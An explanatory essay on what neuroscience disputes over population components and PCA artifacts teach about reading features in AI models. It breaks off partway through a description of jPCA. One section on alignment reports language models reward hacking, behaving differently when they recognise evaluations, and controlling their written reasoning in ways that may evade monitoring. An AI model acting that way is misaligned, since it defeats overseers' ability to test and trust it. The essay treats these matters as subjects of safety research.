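# What neuroscience disputes over population components teach about reading features in AI models

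## What is a population component, and what does it mean to call one real?

A population component is a pattern of activity spread across many neurons. Neuroscientists who record hundreds of cells at once usually use a statistical method to reduce the recording to a few weighted sums, one for each component, and draw conclusions from plots of those sums over time. For more than a decade they have disagreed about what components are. Some think a component is a variable that the brain computes with. Others think it is a convenient description, or even a product of the method that would appear in almost any data.

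Researchers who study the internals of AI language models now make much the same kind of claim. They extract a direction from a model's internal numbers and call it a feature, such as a feature for French text or for deception. Neuroscientists have had longer to develop objections to such claims and controls for testing them. Whether those apply to AI models depends on how the methods work and on what it means to claim to have found a feature.

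### From recordings to components

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) analyses a typical recording of 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. Six possible first frequencies and two possible decisions make 12 conditions. For each neuron in each condition, Kobak and colleagues averaged the activity over repeated trials and smoothed the result into a firing rate that varies through the trial.

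Those rates form a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every moment of every condition. Each column is a list of 832 numbers that gives the population activity at one moment, or equivalently a single point in a space with 832 axes. These points are already partly a construction, because the experimenters recorded the neurons over many sessions and no monkey produced all 832 numbers at once.

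Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to simplify such a table. As Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, define it, the first component is the direction that captures the most variance in the data. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most of what remains, and so on down. Two neurons are enough to see it work. Suppose they fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

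| Moment | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Early, high stimulus | 14 | 22 |
| Early, low stimulus | 12 | 24 |
| Late, high stimulus | 8 | 16 |
| Late, low stimulus | 6 | 18 |

Subtracting each neuron's average (10 for A, 20 for B) gives the four points (4, 2), (2, 4), (−2, −4) and (−4, −2). Each neuron has a variance of 10, so the total is 20, and the covariance between them is 8. The first component is the sum of the two neurons, (A + B)/√2, with a variance of 18, or 90% of the total. The second is the difference, (A − B)/√2, which accounts for the other 10%.

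The sum is high early and low late for both stimuli, while the difference is positive for the high stimulus and negative for the low one throughout. An analyst who kept only the first component, the sum, would retain nine tenths of the variance but lose all information about the stimulus. Real recordings are somewhat similar. Across four datasets from monkeys and rats, Kobak and colleagues found 65–90% of the signal variance in components that follow the course of the trial regardless of condition.

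In matrix form, with X for the table after subtraction of the averages, PCA chooses a matrix D that minimises

‖X − DᵀDX‖²

Here D compresses the neurons' activity into a few components, and its transpose Dᵀ reconstructs the activity from them. The formula includes no information about stimuli or decisions. In the monkey recording, the first six components account for 69% of the variance.

The toy example came out cleanly because the effect of time and the effect of the stimulus happen to lie at right angles. Suppose instead that the stimulus moves only neuron A, by 3 spikes per second up or down, while time still moves both neurons by 3. Both principal components are now blends of time and stimulus. Demixed PCA, the method that Kobak and colleagues propose, looks for components specific to one task variable. It first averages the data so that only the effect of that variable is left (Xₛ,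 for the stimulus) and then minimises

‖Xₛ − FDX‖²

where the rebuilding matrix F no longer has to mirror D. For the altered example one can find the answer by hand. D takes A minus B, which cancels time. F assigns the result to A alone, since B does not respond to the stimulus. The fit is exact. On the monkey recording the demixed components explain almost as much variance as the ordinary ones do, and they separate stimulus from decision. The price is that the experimenter has to name the variables in advance.

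### Features as directions in a language model

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words) and, at every layer, computes a long vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader. Stacking the vectors gives the same kind of table as before, with units as rows and tokens as columns. AI researchers have an easier job in some respects, because they can record every unit without noise and rerun the same text as often as they like. But the columns come from whatever text they choose, so the table has experimental conditions only if they design them.

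Much feature research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model represents a property as a direction and that the projection of the activation vector onto that direction gives the strength of the property. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a model presumably has to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra features by letting the directions overlap. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) credits the seminal work on superposition to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studied small networks whose true features the researchers knew in advance.

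For example, a network could represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, projecting onto its direction gives 1. Projecting onto either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can remove by setting negative numbers to zero. But if the first two features are both active at strength 1, projecting onto each of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. So the scheme works well only if few features are active at a time.

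If models do store features this way, PCA cannot recover them, because it returns at most d directions and forces them all to be at right angles. Interest in superposition led researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller-purpose network that learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation vector x from a few of them:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

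loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each of the m entries of f is a latent, and m is usually many times the number of units. The matching column of W₂ is the latent's direction. The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active latent, and λ sets its strength. Researchers usually hold the columns of W₂ to a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening their directions. A common variant drops the penalty and allows only the k largest latents to be active on any token. In both versions the analyst imposes sparsity, much as PCA requires its directions to be at right angles.

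To train a probe, a researcher collects passages with and without some property and fits weights w and a bias b so that w·x + b tells them apart. This is close to how neuroscientists decode a stimulus from firing rates. Like demixed PCA, it requires the researcher to name a variable in advance. To steer a model, the researcher takes a direction v from a probe, an SAE or another source, replaces x with x + αv while the model is running, and observes how the output changes as α grows.

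### Four levels of claim

When a team reports that it has found a deception feature, the report could mean several things of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that *a component summarises the data*. Six principal components capture 69% of the variance in the monkey recording, a figure calculated directly from the data. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are an unusual example from language models. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation vector, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions are summaries by construction. The team note that this training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, though in their evaluations the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

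A stronger claim is that *a component exceeds what simpler properties predict*. The angles between demixed components show why this needs its own argument. Demixed PCA, unlike PCA, does not force its axes to be perpendicular, yet Kobak and colleagues found that most of theirs nearly were. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) takes such axes, especially when they hold up across separate portions of the data, as support for the view that a population keeps its signals apart. But chance could also produce them. In a space with 832 axes, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, so near-perpendicularity is roughly what chance would give, unless the activity is confined to a few dimensions, where random directions would overlap more. Of the 277 pairs of axes for different task parameters, 38 departed significantly from a right angle, and those are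 harder to attribute to chance. The equivalent check for a language model is to compare a proposed feature with random directions, as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) does for individual neurons.

Another claim is that *a component carries a named variable*. *A single low-dimensional neural component of spinal motor neuron activity* cites a 2009 result by Negro and colleagues on motor units, each a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls. The first principal component of the units' firing explained fluctuations in the muscle's force better than individual units did. In AI, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by exploiting a flaw in the task. Goodfire uses probes to detect the behaviour in real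 time.

Most people who hear the phrase "deception feature" probably assume something stronger still, that the system *uses* the feature. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, review an experiment in which researchers used light to disturb a motor area in mice waiting to lick left or right. Sometimes the activity recovered, but on trials that ended in the wrong choice, it had flipped to the other side of the axis that separates the two choices. For language models, the usual evidence of use is steering. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, pushed activations along the output directions of single neurons and changed the behaviour of open-weight models about as well as trained steering methods did.

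Excellent evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the next. For example, unit 1 of a network might drive the output while unit 2 only copies unit 1 and has no outgoing connections. The two units' activity rises and falls together, so PCA assigns almost all the variance to their sum. That sum predicts the output nearly perfectly, including on new data. A probe could even read the output from unit 2 alone, yet deleting unit 2 would not change the output.

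Neuroscientists worry about this in practice. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, note that the intermediate results of a computation may correlate with whatever an experimenter wants to decode, so finding information in a brain region does not imply that the region passes it on. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* warns that components found without labels may have nothing to do with the task, and that those chosen because they correlate with task variables may have no part in driving behaviour. *High-dimensional cortical signals reveal rich bimodal and working memory-like representations* repeats a warning that there is no reason in principle for the brain to rely on the linear decoders that experimenters like, and argues that nonlinear methods are no better in this respect.

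A component that explains little of the variance can also be the one a downstream circuit needs. In the two-neuron example, a circuit that needed information about the stimulus would have to read the component with 10% of the variance, which an analyst who ranked components by variance would have discarded.

### Units, summaries or single neurons

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what a component most likely is. *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold* (2024) describes two views of a manifold, the low-dimensional surface on or near which population activity lies. It may be a descriptive tool for handling correlated data, or it may reveal more fundamental dynamics, simpler than those of the neurons, that give rise to the recorded activity.

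Dinc and colleagues defend the second view in a strong form. They define latent variables κ as weighted sums of firing rates. In their models, the future of κ depends only on κ itself and outside input, not on any further details of individual cells. They call such a system a latent processing unit if adjusting its connections can also give κ any dynamics. They trained one network to remember two bits. Its connections had a simple structure that allowed just two latent variables, and the four possible memories appeared as four stable points in the plane of those variables. The theory is appealing partly because it would explain representational drift, the finding that individual neurons change what they respond to over time while behaviour stays the same.

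Experimental evidence supports treating populations as units. Almani and colleagues describe monkeys that controlled a cursor through a brain-computer interface. The monkeys adapted faster to changes in the control rule that kept to the existing manifold than to changes that required activity outside it. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) similarly argues that manifolds reflect functional structure and are more than a by-product of correlations.

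However, neither argument shows that a single component is real. The cursor result concerns the manifold as a whole. In the theory of Dinc and colleagues, any invertible linear remixing of the latent variables works equally well, so the theory does not pick out one axis as the true one. They add that a downstream area could read what it needs directly from the neurons, so the network need not track the latent variables explicitly. They also leave it to future experiments to test their hypothesis that real brains use latent processing units.

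The case for treating components as summaries starts from the redundancy of neural activity. *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings* points out that tens of millions of neurons in primary motor cortex control at most hundreds of muscles, so the neurons' activity must overlap and a few signals will describe it well. These signals can simplify interpretation and help run a prosthetic device whether or not the brain uses them. When Kobak and colleagues call components "building blocks", they mean only that each neuron's response is a weighted average of components. They looked for distinct groups of neurons dedicated to particular components, but found a single cluster in every dataset.

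Bayones and colleagues take what seems a sensible middle position. They call the output of a linear method a subspace, and reserve "manifold" for structure that recurs across sessions or animals, has a shape that linear projections miss, and has been shown to constrain the activity. They also defend the study of single neurons, because in many sensory systems a neuron's tuning to a stimulus is still one of the most direct descriptions of the neural code. Neuroscientists turned to populations largely because neurons in higher brain areas respond to several things at once, in ways that change during a trial.

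The argument for single neurons has recently come back in AI, and more forcefully. Early work found neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and superposition became the leading explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal research essay by Cammarata, argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread that evidence. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In Cammarata's preliminary audits of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, and about 7% more had two related jobs. If that holds up, researchers have much less need for a second network to untangle the first.

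This is a large claim, and Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one counts as a single thing. Shone and Dunlap's results are more modest and easier to check. Neurons chosen without any training generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap also find that models implement individual facts in a distributed way, so populations still matter even in their case for neurons. In an artificial network, unlike in the prefrontal cortex, a researcher can look up exactly what each of these neurons contributes, because it adds a fixed, known vector to the model's running state whenever it fires.

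### Feature claims as evidence about alignment

These questions now matter in practice because developers cite evidence from a model's internals when they judge whether it is safe to release. They usually do so in the system card, the document of test results published with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a section of "white-box" analyses, meaning analyses of the model's internals, in the part on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview also has such a section. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of that work, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, with latents labelled, for example, "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

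The demand comes from doubts about the alternative, which is to read what a model writes. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling the contents of its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its goal of fully decomposing models into components. The team now prioritizes research with a more immediate effect on safety, including monitoring activations and investigating why a model misbehaved.

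Evaluation awareness is the clearest case. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, without saying that it has recognised the test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model thought it was being evaluated when its output never said so. They checked these findings with independent methods.

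By the autumn, such readings were being published as a statistic. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, against 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the internal readouts connect the awareness to "a concrete choice or action the model takes".

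That rule implies that the model uses information about being tested, which is a much stronger claim than that its activations carry the information. A judge's score on a reading of the internals is weaker evidence for that claim than a measured change in behaviour would be. cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does, or in which direction.

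## How can a component show a pattern that is not in the data?

Principal components often look like waves. Over time, the first tends to slide from high to low, the second rises and falls once, and later ones oscillate faster. Plotted against each other, they trace arches and loops. PCA produces these shapes for a wide range of data in which nothing oscillates or turns, so an analyst who concludes from them that the system oscillated or passed through a turning point may be wrong, even though the calculation is correct.

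### Neurons that fire slightly out of step

Suppose two neurons respond to an event with the same brief burst of activity, but neuron B responds one moment later than neuron A:

| Moment | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first principal component is the sum of the two neurons' activity, with 70% of the variance, and the second is the difference, with 30%. The sum is a slightly wider burst. The difference goes up, then down, then back to zero, which is one cycle of a wave. Neither neuron does this, since each fires once and stops. An analyst who looked only at the second component might report a signal that reverses halfway through the event.

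Kobak and colleagues derive the general case in an appendix to their paper on demixed PCA. Every neuron follows the same signal z(t), but neuron i has its own strength aᵢ and its own small time shift τᵢ:

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ)

For a small shift, a Taylor expansion replaces the shifted signal with the original signal plus the shift times its slope:

yᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

Let **a** be the list of strengths and **b** the list of products aᵢτᵢ. The population activity is then

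**y**(t) ≈ **a** z(t) + **b** z′(t)

Without the shifts, the activity would move back and forth along the single direction **a**, and PCA would find one component. The shifts add a second direction, **b**, along which the activity follows the derivative of the signal. If **a** and **b** are at right angles, as they are when all the strengths are equal and the shifts average to zero, the covariance matrix is

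C ≈ **aa**ᵀ⟨z²⟩ + **bb**ᵀ⟨z′²⟩

where the angle brackets stand for an average over time. So PCA returns the signal as one component and its derivative as another. Further terms of the expansion add components that resemble the second derivative, the third, and so on. When Kobak and colleagues simulated neurons with bell-shaped responses and random shifts, the first component looked like the true signal and the next ones looked like waves of rising frequency.

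These extra components need not be tiny. For a bell-shaped response with a standard deviation of σ and shifts with a standard deviation of s, the second component has about s²/(2σ²) times the variance of the first. If σ is 250 milliseconds and s is 100 milliseconds, that comes to 8%.

Kobak and colleagues worked out this example because, in their monkey recording, the second and third components for the decision closely resemble the first and second derivatives of the leading one. They think these are probably artifacts of pooling neurons from different sessions, since the timing of the monkeys' responses inevitably varied between sessions. Recording all the neurons together does not entirely remove the problem. Williams reports in *Time-warped Principal Components Analysis of Neural Data* that small timing shifts between trials also create illusory dimensions, for example in recordings from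 retinal cells.

One remedy is to align the trials better. In two tasks where rats set their own pace, Kobak and colleagues stretched or compressed each trial so that five events, such as reward delivery, always fell at the same times. This corrects for differences in behaviour, but not for a neuron that responds late relative to the event.

Checking whether the component carries information about the decision would not expose the artifact. The derivative of a decision signal also differs between the two decisions, so a classifier could read the decision from the component even though it is not a separate signal. If neurons recorded together really do fire in sequence, **b** correctly describes which ones fire early and which fire late, but it would be a mistake to count this as a second thing that the population represents.

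### Smooth data

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) identifies time shifts and smoothness as two common causes of these oscillations. Data are smooth when activity at one moment resembles activity at the next. Nearly all neural data are smooth, partly because researchers smooth firing rates before analysing them.

Smooth data lead to wave-shaped components. If neighbouring moments are alike and distant ones are not, the pattern over time that captures the most variance has to give similar values to neighbours and different values to the two ends, as a slow slide from high to low does. The second pattern must be uncorrelated with the first and still change as slowly as possible, so it rises and falls once. The third adds one more bend. These shapes appear whatever the neurons are doing, as long as their activity changes smoothly.

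The argument applies to space as well as time. In their commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording point out that some of the oldest theoretical insights into neural coding came from the discovery that PCA of images yields waves, because images are smooth across space. To make a more general point, they show three datasets with the same principal components: a single cloud of points, several clouds, and a drawing of a dinosaur. PCA uses only variances and covariances, so it gives the same components for all datasets that share those, and any result is "compatible with a large family of potential realities".

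Dyer and Kording suggest that more flexible methods can help. For example, a method that does not require components to be at right angles can recover the separate clouds in their second dataset. But flexible methods have their own assumptions and can overfit. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a variant of PCA designed to look for rotations, finds them even where they do not exist.

Splitting the data and checking that the same components appear in both halves doesn't help much either. The second half of a recording is as smooth as the first, so the same waves will appear in both.

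### What a random walk looks like

A random walk is the most useful test case because its only structure is that each step starts where the last one ended. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random steps of equal length are almost exactly at right angles, so a two-step walk makes an L with points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

The first principal component of these points runs parallel to the line between the two ends, and the points are in order and evenly spaced along it. On the second component, the two ends have the same value and the middle point has a different one. The first component explains 75% of the variance and the second explains 25%. So two random steps are enough to produce an arch with a turning point in the middle.

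Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, work out the case of many steps. They build on an earlier analysis by Moore and Ahmed, who had applied it to the evolution of influenza. Each position is the previous one plus a random step:

**x**ₜ = **x**ₜ₋₁ + **ξ**ₜ

Stack the n positions as the rows of a matrix X and the n steps as the rows of R. Then SX = R, where S is a fixed matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 just below it, and so X = S⁻¹R. To find the components, one can use the n-by-n table of overlaps between every pair of positions:

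XXᵀ = S⁻¹ R Rᵀ S⁻ᵀ

If there are many more dimensions than steps, RRᵀ becomes the identity matrix, because the steps all have about the same length and lie at right angles to one another. What remains is S⁻¹S⁻ᵀ, which contains no random numbers. All long walks in enough dimensions therefore give the same picture. After subtraction of the average position, the eigenvalues are

λₖ = 1 / (2[1 − cos(πk/n)]) ≈ n²/(π²k²)

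and the position of the walk along component k at step t is

√(2λₖ/n) · cos(πkt/n)

The components are cosines. Since the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, component k has a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance:

| Component | Half-cycles over the whole walk | Share of variance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| 2 | 2 | 15.2% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 3.8% | 86.5% |
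| 5 | 5 | 2.4% | 89.0% |

Twelve components account for 95% of the variance, although the walk has no preferred direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formulas against a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match.

A plot of one cosine against another of a different frequency is a Lissajous curve. Plotting the first component against the second gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Statisticians call this arch the horseshoe artifact. The first against the third gives an S-shaped curve. The second against the third gives a loop that crosses itself, so the system seems to have returned to an earlier state, even though in that many dimensions the walk keeps getting further from where it started.

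The result holds for any distribution of steps, provided they average to zero and spread over many more dimensions than there are steps. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, the first component lies along the drift and the rest behave as before. If each step also pulls the walk back towards a centre by a fraction α of its distance, the walk looks like a walk without the pull for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, or about 50 when α is 0.01. After that, the pull balances the wandering, and the variance gradually spreads more evenly over the components.

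### Training runs, layers and ordered inputs

AI researchers had used PCA to plot the path of a network's weights during training, and found that the first two components held most of the variance. By the formula above, a random walk would give the same result.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, with a random walk. They trained it for 150,000 steps and recorded the weights at every step during the first, middle and last 1,500. The components' variances resembled those of a random walk with a strong drift, and the plots from the middle of training were almost identical to a random walk's. The only visible difference was some extra variance along the first component, which turned the ends of the parabola slightly outwards. This suggests that the weights kept moving in a consistent direction for fairly long stretches.

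An arch in the plot is not evidence that the network learned, or that a distinct phase of learning occurred at the top of the arch, because weights that changed in random steps would have produced an arch too. The evidence that the network learned is that it classified 71% of unfamiliar images correctly.

The comparison applies particularly well to language models when an analyst follows activations from layer to layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds a vector to a running state. The state after layer 10 is the state after layer 9 plus the vector layer 10 adds, which is the equation of a walk with layers as steps. The vectors have thousands of entries and there are usually only a few dozen layers, so the condition about dimensions seems easy to meet.

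Suppose that a model has 32 layers, and so 33 successive states, and that the layers add unrelated vectors of equal length. The first two principal components would hold 60.9% and 15.3% of the variance, almost the same as for an infinitely long random walk. A plot of these two components would show an arch that turns at layer 16, and someone could easily describe that layer as the point where the model stops interpreting its input and begins to prepare its output. The first component follows a cosine, which is nearly flat at both ends, so the path would also appear to start slowly, speed up, and then slow down as if it were settling into a stable state. A random path would thus imitate two patterns that people look for in such plots, a change of stage and an attractor.

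The layers of a real model do not add unrelated vectors, so a real plot will deviate from this picture, but not every deviation is interesting. If later layers add longer vectors, the turning point moves towards the end. If all the layers push in a common direction, that direction dominates the first component. A fair baseline would be a path whose steps have the lengths measured in the model but point in random directions. Only differences from that path need to be explained by what the model computes.

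Much the same is true of inputs arranged along a scale, such as positions in a text, years or whole numbers. If a model has similar activations for neighbours on the scale, PCA will produce waves and arches along it. For positions in a text, the risk is probably greatest when the analyst averages over many texts, since the words in any single text change abruptly from one token to the next. The similarity between neighbours may be a real and useful finding about the model, but the bends in the curve need further evidence.

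### When the pattern is real

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few papers on AI models that address this objection directly. The researchers trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that binds them together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The network learns a vector, called an embedding, for each proton number and each neutron number. When projected onto the first three principal components, the embeddings form a helix that winds upwards as the numbers increase. Since the inputs lie along a scale, a sceptic would suspect that the helix is produced by the principal component analysis and is not in the embeddings themselves.

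Their first argument against this is that a few components are enough for the network to work. They kept only the leading components of the embeddings or activations, set the others to zero and ran the rest of the network. It still made most of its predictions nearly as well. They argue that performance would have dropped a lot if these components were meaningless.

This argument is not very convincing on its own. The leading components of a smooth random path also hold nearly all of its variance, so keeping them preserves the embeddings almost intact, whatever their shape. The experiment shows that the network relies on the part of the space where most of the variance lies, but not that the helix in that space means anything.

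Their second argument is better. In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and the slower ones explain more of the variance. The proton embeddings do not fit this pattern, because their first two components separate even numbers from odd ones, so neighbouring numbers end up apart. In a random walk through 118 points, one for each proton number, the component that alternates at every point would explain about 0.01% of the variance, less than any other component. The split also makes physical sense, because the standard formula for binding energy includes a term that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd.

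A regular helix needs two components that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart, whereas the components of a random walk all have different frequencies. This is some evidence that the helix is not an artefact, although the test would not work for a scale that closes on itself, such as the days of the week, where smoothness alone produces matching pairs of waves. Kitouni and colleagues also found that the helix appears when the network has to predict binding energy, and that changing the helix changes the predictions in an orderly way. For example, stretching it shifts the predicted energies by a constant amount. However, they fitted their helix to whichever part of the projection looked most like one, which makes the good fit less impressive.

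A commenter on the LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* agrees that people have embarrassed themselves by overlooking Lissajous curves, but also warns against the opposite error of dismissing turning points. The commenter argues that if a process develops in stages, the first component tends to become a "developmental clock", and the second tends to reach its extreme at the midpoint of development, even when that is far from the midpoint in ordinary time.

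The L-shaped path from earlier makes this plausible. Suppose a network spends a third of its training in each of three states, and the two jumps between them are at right angles. The records then pile up at the corner and two ends of the L. PCA gives exactly the same picture as it did for two random steps, but now the turning point is a real stage that lasted a third of training. The arch can't distinguish the two cases, but the spacing of the points might, because points cluster at the turning point when the network has reached a real plateau and don't when it is on a long random walk.

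Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, give a good example of the extra evidence such a claim needs. They trained 24 small transformers to infer a linear rule from a handful of examples in the input. The models differed in how many rules their training data contained, from one to an unlimited number. A model can do well by memorising its training rules or by learning ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. Models trained on an intermediate number of rules first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it towards memorisation.

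To draw this plot, Carroll and colleagues saved 2,203 checkpoints of each model, ran them all on the same 512 inputs, and applied PCA to the outputs of all 24 models together. The first two components captured 27.5% of the variance. For 24 unrelated random walks from one starting point, they would have captured only about 7%. The models therefore evidently developed in similar ways, which is not very surprising given that they had the same initial weights and overlapping training data. In the plot, the paths of the models with intermediate numbers of rules bend towards the point for ridge regression and then turn away from it.

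Carroll and colleagues warn in an appendix that turning points like these are not necessarily meaningful, citing Shinn as well as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein. They treat theirs as meaningful only because they match a separate measurement, each model's error on new rules throughout training. In the intermediate models, this error fell and then rose again, reaching its minimum at the turning point in the second component. The minimum came after about 2,600 training steps with 16 rules and about 14,700 with 128 rules.

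The movement of the turning point is not enough evidence on its own, since differences in how fast the models develop could also move it. The error on new rules is stronger evidence because it was not used in the PCA. The positions of the two ideal solutions in the plot are also independent evidence, because Carroll and colleagues calculated the solutions from formulas and left them out of the PCA. The error curve arguably reveals the change of method without any PCA, but the plot also shows that the models' behaviour on familiar problems changed at the same time, since it was made from inputs that follow a rule all the models had trained on.

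Carroll and colleagues also tried different ways of choosing the checkpoints. Their main analysis combines checkpoints at regular intervals with others packed closely together early in training. The early-weighted checkpoints alone gave similar curves, but the regular ones alone gave noticeably different curves. PCA counts every checkpoint equally, so saving more checkpoints from one period gives that period more influence on the components. Choosing which layers or token positions to include affects the components in the same way.

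## Are the rotations found in motor cortex a mechanism or a by-product?

A loop in a plot of components can come from smooth data or from small differences in timing, so a loop alone is poor evidence of a mechanism. The longest-running dispute over this in neuroscience concerns motor cortex, the part of the brain most directly involved in voluntary movement. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues reported that population activity there briefly rotates during a reach, and suggested that the brain builds movements out of such rotations. In *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (2024), Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev count hundreds of later publications using the approach, but find no consensus on what causes the rotations or what they mean.

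### A rhythm in a movement that has none

Researchers had long asked what each neuron in motor cortex represents. On this view, the firing rate of neuron n depends on features of the movement, such as the hand's direction or speed:

rₙ(t) = fₙ(parameter 1, parameter 2, …)

They could not agree on the parameters, partly because a single neuron may speed up and slow down several times during one reach, in a pattern unlike its neighbour's. Churchland and colleagues pursued another idea, that motor cortex is a dynamical system, whose present state largely determines what it does next:

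d**r**/dt = f(**r**) + **u**

Here **r** is the list of all the firing rates and **u** is input from elsewhere. Similarly, a pendulum's position and velocity at one moment determine how it will swing, and a plot of one against the other forms a loop. Preparing to reach would be like lifting the pendulum to a chosen height, and the movement would follow from letting go.

Four monkeys saw a target, waited for a cue and then reached for it, sometimes around barriers. The nine datasets each covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach. In every dataset, the population state rotated in the same direction for all kinds of reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. The rotation lasted only 1 to 1.5 cycles, and its starting point depended on the activity during preparation. Churchland and colleagues found similar rotations in the nervous system of a swimming leech and in a walking monkey, where rhythmic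 activity is expected. Reaching is not rhythmic, so they needed to explain what purpose the rotation would serve.

They proposed that a few oscillations could add up to the activity a muscle needs. In one dataset, they modelled the activity of the shoulder muscle as the sum of a 2.8 Hz and a 0.3 Hz oscillation, with amplitudes and phases that differed between reaches. Across datasets, the correlation between modelled and recorded muscle activity was 0.97 to 0.99. This shows that the idea is workable, but the fit is less impressive than it sounds because the model has five adjustable numbers for every reach (two amplitudes, two phases and an offset), which is a lot for one short, smooth curve.

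A test with fast and slow reaches is more convincing. If neurons represent the movement, their activity should unfold faster when the hand moves faster, whereas if a rotation of fixed frequency generates the movement, it should keep its speed and change only in size. In the two monkeys that did this task, the rotation was larger and slightly slower during fast reaches (1.4 against 1.6 cycles per second in one monkey, 1.9 against 2.1 in the other), a result that the method does not guarantee.

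### How jPCA finds a rotation

Churchland and colleagues designed jPCA to look for a plane in which activity rotates, because such a plane may lie at an angle to all the principal components. The method starts from firing rates averaged over trials and sampled every 10 milliseconds, over a 200-millisecond window that opens just before the movement-related activity begins.

The analyst first subtracts, for each neuron at each moment, its average over all the reaches. This leaves only the ways in which reaches differ from one another. Ordinary PCA then reduces the data to six components, so that the population state at any moment is a list **x** of six numbers. From successive time points the analyst calculates how fast **x** is changing, and looks for a fixed matrix M that predicts the change from the state:

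d**x**/dt ≈ M**x**

M has to be skew-symmetric, meaning each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal (Mᵀ = −M). Finally, the analyst finds the plane in which the fitted M produces the fastest rotation and plots the data in that plane.

In two dimensions a skew-symmetric matrix has one free number, ω, and the model is

dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

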